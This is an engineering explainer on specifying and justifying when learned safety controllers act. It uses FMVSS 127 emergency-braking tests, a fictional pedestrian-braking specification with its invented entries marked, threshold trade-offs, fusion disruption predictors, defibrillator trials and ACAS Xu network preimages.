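*s* ∈ N implies O(*s*) ∩ A = ∅

The controller must act on every input that a must-act situation can produce, and must not act on any input that a must-not-act situation can produce. Many activation sets satisfy both conditions, so a manufacturer can retrain the network without rewriting the specification, as long as the new version still satisfies them.

The formulas also show how a specification can be impossible to meet. Suppose a steel plate on the road and a stopped car can produce the same radar reading and the same memory. If the plate is in N and the car is in M, no controller that relies on that radar can meet both requirements, however long its developers train it. They have to add a sensor, move one of the cases into the undecided band, or accept some rate of errors. Some overlap is likely with real sensors, so the field list includes tolerated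 errors even though the regions seem absolute.

### What FMVSS 127 fixes

FMVSS 127, the American standard for automatic emergency braking, takes this approach without using these terms. Its collision-avoidance tests specify points in the must-act region, and its false-activation tests specify points in the must-not-act region. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the text as it stood in August 2026.

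| Test | Car's speed (km/h) | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead slowing at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80, following 12–40 m behind | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 | No contact |
| Child emerging from behind parked vehicles | 10–50 | No contact |
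| Adult standing in the path | 10–55 | No contact |
| Adult walking along the path | 10–65 | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap between two parked vehicles | 80 | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

Testers can pick any speed within a range, so a manufacturer cannot tune the car for a few known speeds. Carmakers asked NHTSA to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused, so the standard allows no missed activations in track tests.

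The standard does not state when braking must begin, but anyone can work out the latest moment. A car travelling at speed *v* that starts braking at a time to collision of τ is *v*τ from a stationary obstacle. At deceleration *a* it needs *v*² / (2*a*) to stop, so it stops short only if

τ > *v* / (2*a*)

At a deceleration of 9 m/s², this gives 0.62 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.23 seconds at 80 km/h, not counting brake delay. A controller that always braked at 1.0 second would pass the stopped-vehicle test at 40 km/h but fail it at 80 km/h.

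The rule sets no similar limit on braking too early. Its two false-activation tests use a plate and a gap, and neither checks whether the car brakes far too early for a real obstacle. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to define an "imminent" collision, which might have created such a limit. NHTSA left the word with its plain meaning and removed it from the performance test for vehicles ahead, to make clear that the test does not evaluate timing. In NHTSA's research, the time to collision at which braking started varied by at least 0.15 seconds across tests of three cars. The agency replied that the rule dictates neither the timing nor the force of braking, so manufacturers have a wide range in which to choose when braking starts.

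What counts as an activation depends on the purpose. The standard defines the onset of automatic braking as a deceleration of 0.15 g, but a car fails a false-activation test only at 0.25 g of added braking, about 2.5 m/s². A car that brakes at 0.2 g for the steel plate has begun automatic braking under that definition but still passes the test. A specification that says the car "must not brake" for the plate would therefore be stricter than the law, perhaps unintentionally.

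The tests leave out many ordinary driving conditions. They take place on a dry surface between 0 and 40 °C, with no rain or fog. The light must be at least 2,000 lux for daylight tests and at most 0.2 lux for dark ones, which excludes dusk and most streets with working lamps. Emergency braking for pedestrians has to operate at speeds up to 73 km/h, but the crossing tests only go up to 60 km/h. The Uber car in Tempe was travelling at about 72 km/h when its sensors first detected the woman. A new car would be required to have working pedestrian braking at that speed, but no crossing test would have checked it.

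The standard specifies even less about when the system must not act. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article in the trucking press, reports complaints from truck drivers about braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. The standard does not apply to heavy trucks, but similar scenes could cause a car to brake falsely. The tests would not reveal this, because they use a straight path and exclude overhead structures. NHTSA's original rule of May 2024 discussed alternatives to the false-activation tests, including documentation of the manufacturer's process and a requirement to store data, but the standard as adopted contains the two track tests and neither of those alternatives.

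As of December 2026, the compliance date is still 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. Despite its headline, NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, announces only a proposal, which would move the dates to September 2031 and September 2032 if adopted. The agency reported that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests, and it asked for data on false braking. A legal challenge by the carmakers' association is also pending. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

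The dispute is partly about how close the two regions can be. According to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, the association calls avoidance at up to 100 km/h unrealistic and predicts erratic braking. The worry is reasonable because, by the formula above, doubling the speed doubles the time to collision at which braking has to start. The controller must then predict everyone's position further ahead, with more chances to be wrong. Whether this makes false activations common depends on the sensors and the network. Performance has improved quickly in at least one test. NHTSA cited results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 to 56 per cent between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

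### Where the promise applies

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing such domains, groups the conditions into scenery (such as road type and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A common vocabulary makes it harder to write vague conditions such as "good weather".

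The domain limits the must-act region, since a manufacturer promises braking only in conditions for which it designed the system. It should not limit the must-not-act region in the same way. If the domain excludes snow, the car may miss a pedestrian in a snowstorm without breaching its specification, but it still should not brake hard on an empty motorway when snowflakes cause a false camera detection. The specification must therefore state whether the function switches off outside the domain and, if it stays on, which prohibitions still apply.

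The system or the driver must also be able to recognise a boundary. "Rain below 5 mm per hour" is precise, but a car whose rain sensor reports only "wet" or "dry" cannot detect when the rain exceeds that limit. The American standard addresses part of this problem by requiring the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including loss of performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and to light a warning if it can no longer meet the requirements.

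Narrowing the domain is an easy way to make a weak controller comply, but regulators can limit how far it is narrowed. UNECE allows an off switch for the driver, whereas FMVSS 127 allows one only in police vehicles and permits deactivation in a few other circumstances, such as low-range four-wheel drive or towing mode.

### A complete specification for pedestrian braking

The example below is for a fictional car. A trained network gives each person it detects a collision score between 0 and 1, and a written rule uses the score to apply the brakes. Asterisks mark invented entries, and the others follow FMVSS 127.

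| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and hazard | Avoid hitting a pedestrian with the front of the car, or reduce the impact speed. Unneeded braking can cause a rear-end collision* |
| Signals | Camera at 20 frames per second*; radar distance in m and closing speed in m/s*; road speed in km/h from the wheels*; collision score, no unit*. If the camera or radar fails, light the warning lamp |
| Condition | Score of at least 0.9* |
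| Must-act region | All pedestrian cases in FMVSS 127, at the speeds listed there. On wet roads, the same cases up to 40 km/h* |
| Must-not-act region | The steel plate and the gap between parked vehicles at 80 km/h. At any speed: shadows, guardrails, and people walking parallel to the road at least 2 m outside the car's path* |
| Undecided band | Everything else, including other pedestrian cases at dusk and on lit streets* |
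| Persistence and reset | Three consecutive frames*. Braking ends when the car stops or the score stays below 0.6 for 0.5 s*. It may repeat without limit*. A change of label does not erase an object's history* |
| Inhibiting conditions | Speed of 10 km/h or less*; low-range four-wheel drive; towing mode |
| Action and its limits | Deceleration of 9 m/s², reached within 0.3 s*, even if the collision is unavoidable*. In the must-not-act region, less than 0.25 g of added braking |
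| Priority | Above cruise control, below stability control* |
| Human override | Flooring the accelerator cancels braking*. No off switch. Sound and light warn the driver |
| Expected activation rate | One per 50,000 km, assuming mixed city and motorway driving* |
| Tolerated errors | False: one per 500,000 km*. Missed: none in the FMVSS 127 tests, and one in 200 simulated must-act cases* |
| Operational design domain | Paved public roads, −10 to 40 °C, rain below 5 mm per hour* |
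| Versions | Network 4.2, braking rule 1.7, threshold file 12* |
| Evidence | Hazard analysis H-31, track report T-88, simulation report S-140* |
| Approver and change history | Head of vehicle safety, 3 November 2026. Version 6 raises the required frames from two to three after false braking near bus shelters* |

Readers can check some entries against each other with simple arithmetic. A car travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, and braking at 9 m/s² stops in 15.4 m. Waiting from the first to the third frame takes 0.1 seconds, in which the car travels 1.7 m. If the braking force builds up steadily over 0.3 seconds, the car needs about another 2.5 m to stop. The score must therefore first reach 0.9 when the car is at least 19.6 m away, or about 1.2 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian.

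In the test with an adult crossing from the right, the mannequin starts 4 m from the centre of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h, so it takes at least 2.9 seconds to get there. For the car to stop short, the network must recognise the danger within about 1.7 seconds of the first step. A reviewer can work out that requiring ten frames instead of three would use up another 0.35 seconds.

A tolerated rate of one false activation per 500,000 km amounts to one in more than 30 years for a car driven 15,000 km a year, but 30,000 a year for a fleet of a million such cars. The two rates in the table also imply that one activation in ten may be false. The tolerated rate may still be acceptable, but whoever approves it should see the annual total for the fleet. The specification should cite, under "evidence", the analysis behind the score of 0.9.

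The undecided band is probably the weakest entry, because "everything else" includes many pedestrians, and an author could be tempted to leave every hard case there. One remedy is to list the important known cases in the band with a reason for each. A reviewer could then object before the car goes on sale if, for example, lit streets shouldn't be in the band.

### Can anyone define "pedestrian" for a camera?

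The entries above depend on words such as "pedestrian", and a sceptic can object that nobody knows how to define them in terms of the pixels a network receives. A person may be crouching, using a wheelchair or half hidden by a van, and a picture of a person may be printed on the side of a bus. Without a definition, the must-act region has no definite boundary, so the specification only looks precise.

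A specification describes the world, so it does not have to define a pedestrian in pixels. People looking at a scene can usually agree on whether it contains one. FMVSS 127 avoids the remaining disputes by using adult and child mannequins that a separate regulation specifies. Anyone can check whether a mannequin meets that regulation without looking at an image from the car.

Mannequins make the tests repeatable, but they cover few kinds of people, so developers also need a data specification, which states what the training and test data must contain and how image labellers should treat doubtful cases. For the fictional car, it might require 2,000 recorded crossings by people pushing bicycles, prams or trolleys, a third of them at night, and instruct labellers to mark all these people as pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, goes further and says that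 developers must derive and then verify safety-related requirements for the data set itself.

A data specification settles whether a given scene belongs in the must-act region, and a reviewer can count the scenes of each kind. It cannot guarantee that the network has learned the intended distinction or that the list of kinds is complete. For example, a team that listed clothing, posture and lighting but forgot umbrellas could meet every requirement, and its car could still fail to detect people carrying umbrellas in the rain.

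For some objects, the author can make the specification depend less on the exact label. It could require braking for anything taller than 80 cm that is moving into the car's path, however the network classifies it. This rule would have covered the woman in Tempe under every label Uber's system gave her. It would also cover a wheeled bin blown across the road, so the author would have to decide whether braking for the bin is a false activation.

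## How is the threshold of a learned trigger chosen and justified?

The fictional car in the previous section applies its brakes when a collision score reaches 0.9. A reviewer cannot tell from that number whether 0.8 or 0.95 would have been safer. To justify the threshold, the manufacturer needs recorded cases with known outcomes and a judgement of how bad each kind of error is.

### Weighing the two errors

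Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed dangers more common. The table below uses invented counts for a network that scored 10 million decision windows, 100 of them dangerous. A decision window is a short stretch of input for which the controller decides once whether to act. The last three columns add up the errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed danger as 10, 100 or 500.

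| Threshold | Missed dangers | False alarms | Cost at 10 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 200 | 240 | 600 | 2,200 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 50 | 170 | 1,250 | 6,050 |

The expected-cost rule is to choose the threshold *t* with the lowest value of

*C*<sub>M</sub> × *M*(*t*) + *C*<sub>F</sub> × *F*(*t*)

where *M* and *F* are the numbers of missed and false activations and *C*<sub>M</sub> and *C*<sub>F</sub> are the costs of one of each. The best threshold in the table is 0.95, 0.90 or 0.80, depending on the cost of a miss.

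Choosing a threshold doesn't require knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 avoids eight misses and adds 150 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.80 avoids three more misses and adds 800 false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 267 times as bad. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 200 times as bad can therefore agree on 0.90.

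Some engineers will object to putting a price on an injury. They can instead limit false alarms and accept whatever misses result, but anyone with the table can still work out the range of prices for which that choice makes sense. It is better to write that range down and have someone accept it. False braking is also much more dangerous with a lorry close behind than on an empty road, so engineers should record that using one threshold for both cases is a compromise.

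If the score were a true probability *p* that action is needed, the rule would be simpler. The controller should act when *p* × *C*<sub>M</sub> exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>F</sub>, that is, when

*p* > *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 on a true probability would imply that false braking is nine times as bad as hitting someone.

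A calibration check, which compares scores with observed frequencies, shows that the network's score is not a true probability. Of the 158 windows in the table that scored between 0.90 and 0.95, 8 (5 per cent) were dangerous. Of the 803 that scored between 0.80 and 0.90, 3 (0.4 per cent) were dangerous. The 1 per cent cut-off falls between these two groups, at a score of 0.90, which agrees with the table.

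A gap this large can come from the training data, because developers usually include many more dangerous scenes than a driver would meet. Suppose one training window in 200 was dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 on the road. A score of 0.9 that was accurate for the training data means the odds of danger are 9 to 1. On the road those odds shrink by a factor of about 500, so the probability of danger is about 1.8 per cent.

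### When danger is rare

At a threshold of 0.80, the invented network looks excellent. It catches 99 per cent of dangers and raises an alarm in only 0.01 per cent of safe windows. But with one dangerous window in 100,000, the 10 million windows produce 99 warranted alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only 99 / 1,099, or 9 per cent, of activations are warranted. In general, the warranted share is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

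where *b* is the share of windows that are dangerous (the base rate), *d* the share of dangers caught and *f* the share of safe windows that raise an alarm. To make half of the activations warranted, developers would have to cut *f* by a factor of ten. Catching the last 1 per cent of dangers would barely change the result.

A threshold can be right even if its warranted share is low. At a cost of 500 per miss, 0.80 was the best choice in the table, and it may suit a warning light. The same threshold is much harder to defend for emergency braking, because unneeded braking can injure people.

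The number of false alarms per hour also depends on the length of the window. If each window is one frame from a camera running at 20 frames per second, there are 72,000 windows an hour, and a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent produces 7.2 false alarms an hour. The fictional car is allowed one false activation per 500,000 km, which takes 10,000 hours at an average of 50 km/h. If every false frame applied the brakes, the car would have 72,000 false activations over that distance.

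### Why three frames are not three opinions

Requiring persistence seems to solve this problem while missing few additional dangers. Suppose the controller must see three alarming frames in a row, and errors in different frames are independent. The chance of three false frames is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion, which amounts to one false activation in about 14 million hours. The chance of catching a danger that lasts only three frames is 0.99³, because the controller must detect it in all of them, so the missed share rises from 1 to 3 per cent.

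However, successive frames are not independent. They are 50 milliseconds apart and show almost the same scene, so a shadow that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like a person in the next. Suppose each false frame has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another. False frames then come in runs averaging ten frames, so seven false frames an hour make about 0.7 runs an hour. Of these runs, 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) last at least three frames and trigger the brakes. The result is a false activation roughly every 1.7 hours, whereas assuming independence gave one every 14 million hours.

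In the fictional specification, version 6 raised the requirement from two frames to three after false braking near bus shelters. With errors this closely correlated, the change would have removed only one in ten false activations.

A longer hold of 30 frames would work better, removing about 95 per cent of the false runs, but it would take almost 1.5 seconds. That is too long for the car in the specification, which must recognise a pedestrian about 1.2 seconds before it would reach them. A second sensor that fails for different reasons can help more, since a shadow that causes a false camera detection gives no radar echo. In either case, the team should measure how long false runs last in continuous recordings instead of multiplying the error rates of single frames.

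### Fusion experiments

Nuclear fusion researchers have published detailed evidence on learned scores with written thresholds. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses confinement, and the heat and electromagnetic forces can damage the machine. One response is to inject a large amount of gas, which radiates the energy away more evenly. The injection also ends the discharge (a single run of the machine), so a false alarm can cut an experiment short.

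*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned trigger on a Chinese tokamak, from input signals to gas injection. Every millisecond, a network takes in eight signals, including the plasma's current, density, radiation and position, and outputs a probability of disruption. If the probability exceeds a preset threshold, the control system triggers the gas injection. The team chose the threshold by testing a range of values on validation data, and counted a warning as successful only if it came at least 15 milliseconds before the disruption.

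In 160 later discharges, the system caught 42 of 51 disruptions and raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 normal discharges, or 16.5 per cent. The average false-alarm rate in earlier tests on shuffled data was 7.2 per cent. At that rate there would have been about eight false alarms, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues point out that shuffling mixes discharges from different operating periods and makes the training and test sets more alike. Data recorded after the training period give a more realistic estimate of how a threshold will perform in future use.

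DIII-D, an American tokamak, predicts disruptions with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that together produce a score. *Initial Results of a Machine Learning-based Real Time Disruption Predictor on DIII-D*, by Rea, Erickson and colleagues, reports that the forest uses nine plasma parameters and data from more than 10,000 discharges. Another abstract with the same title, by Rea, Granetz and colleagues, claimed a "very low rate of false alarms". *A real-time machine learning-based disruption predictor in DIII-D* (2019) reported that the forest, after running in real time on more than 900 discharges, could detect almost all disruptions with an average warning of a few hundred milliseconds, but at a "high cost of false alarms". Both descriptions could be true at different thresholds, and readers cannot compare them without the threshold and the counts for each.

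Many of the false alarms on DIII-D came in the first 500 milliseconds after the plasma current levelled off. Restricting when the predictions counted improved performance. In a trigger specification, this restriction would be an inhibiting condition, which can remove a cluster of false activations without making the controller less sensitive at other times.

Researchers have used the same method with very different thresholds on other machines. *An application of survival analysis to disruption prediction via Random Forests* (2019) reports an optimised rule for Alcator C-Mod that raised an alarm if the score rose above 0.35 and did not fall below 0.05 during a 5-millisecond window. *Disruption Prevention Via Interpretable Data-Driven Algorithms On DIII-D And EAST* (Rea, Montes and colleagues, 2021) reports a threshold of 0.8 on EAST, in China, which gave about 92 per cent true positives,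 10 per cent false positives and an average warning of over a second. The EAST forest was trained on about 400 disruptions at high density and about 400 normal cases, and the team tested it under similar conditions. A score of 0.8 from one forest need not mean the same as 0.8 from another, so a threshold can be interpreted only alongside the model that produces the score.

Average warning times can also mislead, because an average taken over successful alarms leaves out missed disruptions. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) reports that APODIS, the predictor then in use at JET, a large tokamak in England, had a success rate of 85.38 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 2.46 per cent and an average warning of 350 milliseconds. Mitigation needed at least 30 milliseconds. The same work tested a network that predicted both the probability of a disruption and the time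 until it. When an alarm required a probability of at least 0.95 and a predicted time of at most half a second, the average warning was 929 milliseconds. Looser limits gave earlier alarms. Yet in one discharge the predicted probability was still low when the plasma disrupted, so no alarm would have sounded.

*Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) describes the same trade-off for persistence as in a car, where a 200-millisecond hold reduces false alarms but may add missed ones. It also reports that a significant number of destabilising events, such as a build-up of impurities, occurred within 200 milliseconds of the "false" alarms. Whether those alarms were errors depends on whether the trigger should respond only to disruptions or also to dangerous conditions that the plasma survives. The team has to decide this before it plots any error curve.

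### The same threshold procedure, three different results

Even a sound procedure can produce a fragile threshold. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, compared several kinds of predictor on data from DIII-D, C-Mod and EAST. They set each predictor's threshold so that about 1 per cent of normal discharges in a calibration set raised an alarm, then applied it unchanged to unseen discharges. An alarm had to come at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption.

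The study's best DIII-D predictor was trained three times, with only the random seed changed. The three versions ranked discharges by risk about equally well, scoring from 0.77 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the frozen thresholds applied, their alarms scored 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613 on a measure that combines timely detection with the share of alarms that are useful. A manufacturer that retrained its network and kept the old procedure could therefore get a much worse trigger without seeing much change in the usual accuracy figures.

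Part of the problem is that few cases determine the threshold. A tenth of the DIII-D database contains roughly 740 normal discharges, so a target of 1 per cent depends on about seven of them. When Koshizuka and Yaguchi resampled the calibration data and kept the trained models fixed, the average result still ranged from about 0.29 to 0.53. A record that gives a threshold to two decimal places should also give this range.

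Performance also differed between machines, even though each predictor was trained on data from its own machine. The best average result was 0.781 on EAST, 0.384 on DIII-D and 0.308 on C-Mod. Using a predictor on a machine it was not trained on is even harder. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024) held out C-Mod as the "new machine" because many of its disruptive discharges behave differently from those on the other two.

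One response is to keep adjusting the threshold as data arrive. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) tested this on the EAST tokamak from the first discharge, and 12.35 per cent of alarms came too late and 1.76 per cent too early. In the late cases, the warning signs lasted less than the 20 milliseconds needed for mitigation, so no threshold could have triggered the alarm in time. The paper recommended faster gas injection.

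*Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026) describes prediction without any disruption data from the target machine as still an open research problem, and cites a limit of less than 1 per cent on disruptions at full power. On EXL-50U, where nearly a third of the test discharges disrupted, 70 per cent of alarms were correct. If only one discharge in 100 disrupted, and the system still missed the same share of disruptions and raised false alarms on the same share of other discharges, about 5 per cent of alarms would be correct.

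### MADIT-RIT: what settings alone can do

The fusion studies measure errors, but they do not show how a different threshold would affect people. The medical trial MADIT-RIT does, although its triggers were written rules rather than learned. The trial's devices, implantable cardioverter-defibrillators, treat dangerously fast heart rhythms with a shock or rapid pacing. They act when the heart rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time.

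The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes the design. Investigators randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups:

- Conventional settings (514 patients): treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, or after 1 second at 200 or more.
- High-rate settings (500 patients): treatment only at 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds.
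- Delayed settings (the remaining 486): treatment at 170 to 199 only after 60 seconds.

A ten-second burst at 185 beats per minute would thus meet the rate and time conditions in the conventional group but not in the other two. The conventional devices also checked for rhythms that start in the upper chambers of the heart, for which a shock is usually the wrong treatment.

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, a review, gives hazard ratios for high-rate settings compared with conventional ones of 0.21 for inappropriate therapy and 0.45 for death from any cause. The second ratio means that patients with high-rate settings died at 45 per cent of the rate of those with conventional settings. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) attributes the lower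 mortality to the high-rate settings. Because the investigators assigned the settings at random, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain it.

Appropriate treatments also became less frequent, but adverse outcomes did not increase, which suggests that many of the slower abnormal rhythms stop on their own. An activation could therefore be "appropriate", meaning that the device had identified the rhythm correctly, and still be unnecessary. A team that had counted those treatments as successes would have overestimated the harm of raising the threshold.

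The reasons for the lower mortality are less certain. The American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis generating, and Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues wrote in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that the cause had not been fully evaluated. But there is similar evidence from other trials. *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies*, a meta-analysis, found 26 per cent lower mortality across four randomised trials (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 40 per cent) and no significant difference in fainting across the studies it pooled.

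One of the trials in the review, ADVANCE III, tested persistence. Its standard devices required 18 of 24 intervals between beats to be fast, and the others required 30 of 40. At 200 beats per minute, that raises the minimum wait from 5.4 to 9 seconds. Patients with the longer wait had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often.

The best setting can also depend on the sensors. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber cardioverter-defibrillator*, a later analysis of the OPTION trial, compared cut-offs of 170 and 200 beats per minute. For patients whose devices had a lead in one chamber of the heart, the higher cut-off reduced the percentage who had inappropriate shocks, but it made no difference for those with leads in two chambers. Patients were not randomly assigned to the cut-offs, so this is weaker evidence than MADIT-RIT.

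These results show that changing a number in the settings can affect how many people die, even when the device and the form of its rule stay the same. They do not mean that every controller should wait longer, because a patient can often tolerate a fast rhythm for several seconds, while a car may have only one second to brake.

### What the record must hold

A threshold record should let a second team repeat the choice and see when it has expired.

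| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Data set | Dates, places, how cases were selected and labelled, and the share that was dangerous; confirmation that the model did not train on them |
| Definition of errors | What counts as a false activation, and how early a correct one must come |
| Cost assumptions | The range for the cost of a miss relative to a false activation, and who accepted it |
| Curve | Missed and false activations at each candidate threshold, with the uncertainty in each |
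| Chosen point | The threshold and persistence, the model version, and the expected share of warranted activations in service |
| Calibration check | Observed frequency of danger in each band of scores, at the base rate expected in service |
| Review conditions | The changes and measurements that require a new choice |

The team should choose the threshold on one data set and report its performance on another. If it tries 50 thresholds on one data set and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck.

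Some changes should prompt a review of the threshold even if no problem has appeared. Retraining, a new camera, or a change in image processing can alter the scale of the scores, and entering a new market can change the base rate. Each of these changes should require a new curve and calibration check, even if the team keeps the same threshold.

Other reviews depend on drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in how often the controller acts. Suppose a fleet of the fictional cars drives 50 million km a month. The tolerated rate then allows about 100 false activations a month. If these occur independently, the monthly count will typically vary by about 10, so the record could require a review when the count reaches 130. A sharp fall in activations needs attention too, because it can mean the controller has started to miss dangers.

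New evidence about harm can also make a threshold out of date even if the device hasn't changed. *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator* reports that defibrillators in Japan were usually set to treat fast rhythms from a lower limit of 150 to 170 beats per minute. After the MADIT-RIT trial, the recommended limit became 170 or more, with a 60-second delay or monitoring alone. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that devices implanted and first programmed before the new evidence far outnumber those implanted each year. A manufacturer that revises a threshold for new products therefore also needs a list of the products still using the old one.

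## How can one work out when a trained controller will act?

A threshold record shows how often a learned controller is likely to act wrongly, but not which inputs will make it act. Finding those inputs requires recovering the activation set from the trained model. Much of the research on this uses small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, because they have only a few inputs and each has a physical meaning.

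### ACAS X and its networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that tell a pilot or an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its developers intend ACAS Xa, which gives climb and descent advisories, to replace the older TCAS II. ACAS Xu adds left and right turns for unmanned aircraft. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) describes ACAS sXu, a variant for small unmanned aircraft.

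Nobody wrote rules for when these systems should alert. Developers built a mathematical model of encounters that penalises near collisions and false or inconsistent warnings, and a computer used it to calculate a score for each advisory in each situation. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven inputs for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu:

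- distance to the intruder
- direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The controller has five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. An activation is any advisory other than "clear of conflict". Each advisory depends partly on the one given a second earlier, so the same encounter can lead to different advisories.

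The score table covers 120 million combinations of inputs and takes up over 2 GB, even after developers thinned it by a factor of 180. That is too large for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the scores. Their final design has 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 270 hidden neurons, the units between input and output.

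The networks do not copy the table exactly. A single large network that the team tried first chose a different advisory in 2.02 per cent of the table's states, about 2.4 million. Behaviour between the table's entries also differs, because the original system uses the nearest entry while a network produces a smooth curve. In one simulated encounter, the networks advised a turn seven seconds before the table did, which avoided a near mid-air collision. Documentation based on the table would have given the time of that alert as seven seconds too late.

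### The preimage of an advisory

If *f* is the function that a network computes and *Y* is a set of outputs, the preimage of *Y* is

*f*⁻¹(*Y*) = { *x* : *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* }

that is, all the inputs that lead to an output in *Y*. For a strong left turn, *Y* contains every set of five scores in which "strong left" is the highest. The activation set of the 45 networks consists of the preimages of the four turning advisories in each network, which makes 180 preimages in all.

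The preimage of an advisory is a collection of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces (polygons in two dimensions). This is because the networks use ReLU neurons, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, then output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula. The inputs that produce that pattern satisfy linear inequalities, so they fill a polytope. Any boundary between advisories within that polytope is also flat, so it splits the polytope into smaller ones.

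A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand. In this invented example, *d* is the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 10 km, and *v* is the closing speed in hundreds of metres per second, from 0 to 3. The network calculates

*a* = max(0, 2*v* − *d*)

*b* = max(0, *d* + *v* − 10)

score = *a* + 2*b*

and the system alerts when the score is at least 1.

| Neuron *a* | Neuron *b* | Score | Alerts when |
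|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | Never |
| On | Off | 2*v* − *d* | *d* ≤ 2*v* − 1 |
| Off | On | 2(*d* + *v* − 10) | *d* + *v* ≥ 10.5 |
| On | On | Cannot occur: *d* would have to be below 6 and above 7 | |

The preimage of "alert" consists of two triangles. The first is sensible. At a closing speed of 200 m/s, for example, the system alerts when the intruder is within 3 km. The second is a mistake. At 300 m/s, the system alerts within 5 km, stays silent between 5 and 7.5 km, and alerts again beyond 7.5 km. Testing only intruders up to 7 km away would have missed the second triangle, but it follows directly from the inequalities.

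### Exact regions and guaranteed approximations

In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret do the same calculation by computer, working backwards from the output. They start with the inequalities that must hold for one advisory to score highest, rewrite them in terms of the last hidden layer, and repeat this for each earlier layer until the inequalities involve only the network's inputs. At each ReLU layer, they must consider every on/off pattern separately.

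The number of patterns doubles with each neuron. For one fixed angle between the aircraft, Matoba and Fleuret mapped the exact advisory regions of a 16-neuron network, which has 65,536 possible patterns. One of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 2²⁷⁰ possible patterns, a number with 82 digits. As in the toy network, many patterns cannot occur, but a program still has to rule them out.

The usual alternative is to evaluate the network on a grid of points, which leaves gaps. Matoba and Fleuret divided a three-input space into cubes and counted those whose corners did not all produce the same advisory. With 40 divisions per input, these made up 5.1 per cent of the 64,000 cubes. With 200 divisions, the share fell to 1 per cent, but there were 8 million cubes to check. The boundary between advisories lies somewhere inside these cubes, but the grid does not show where.

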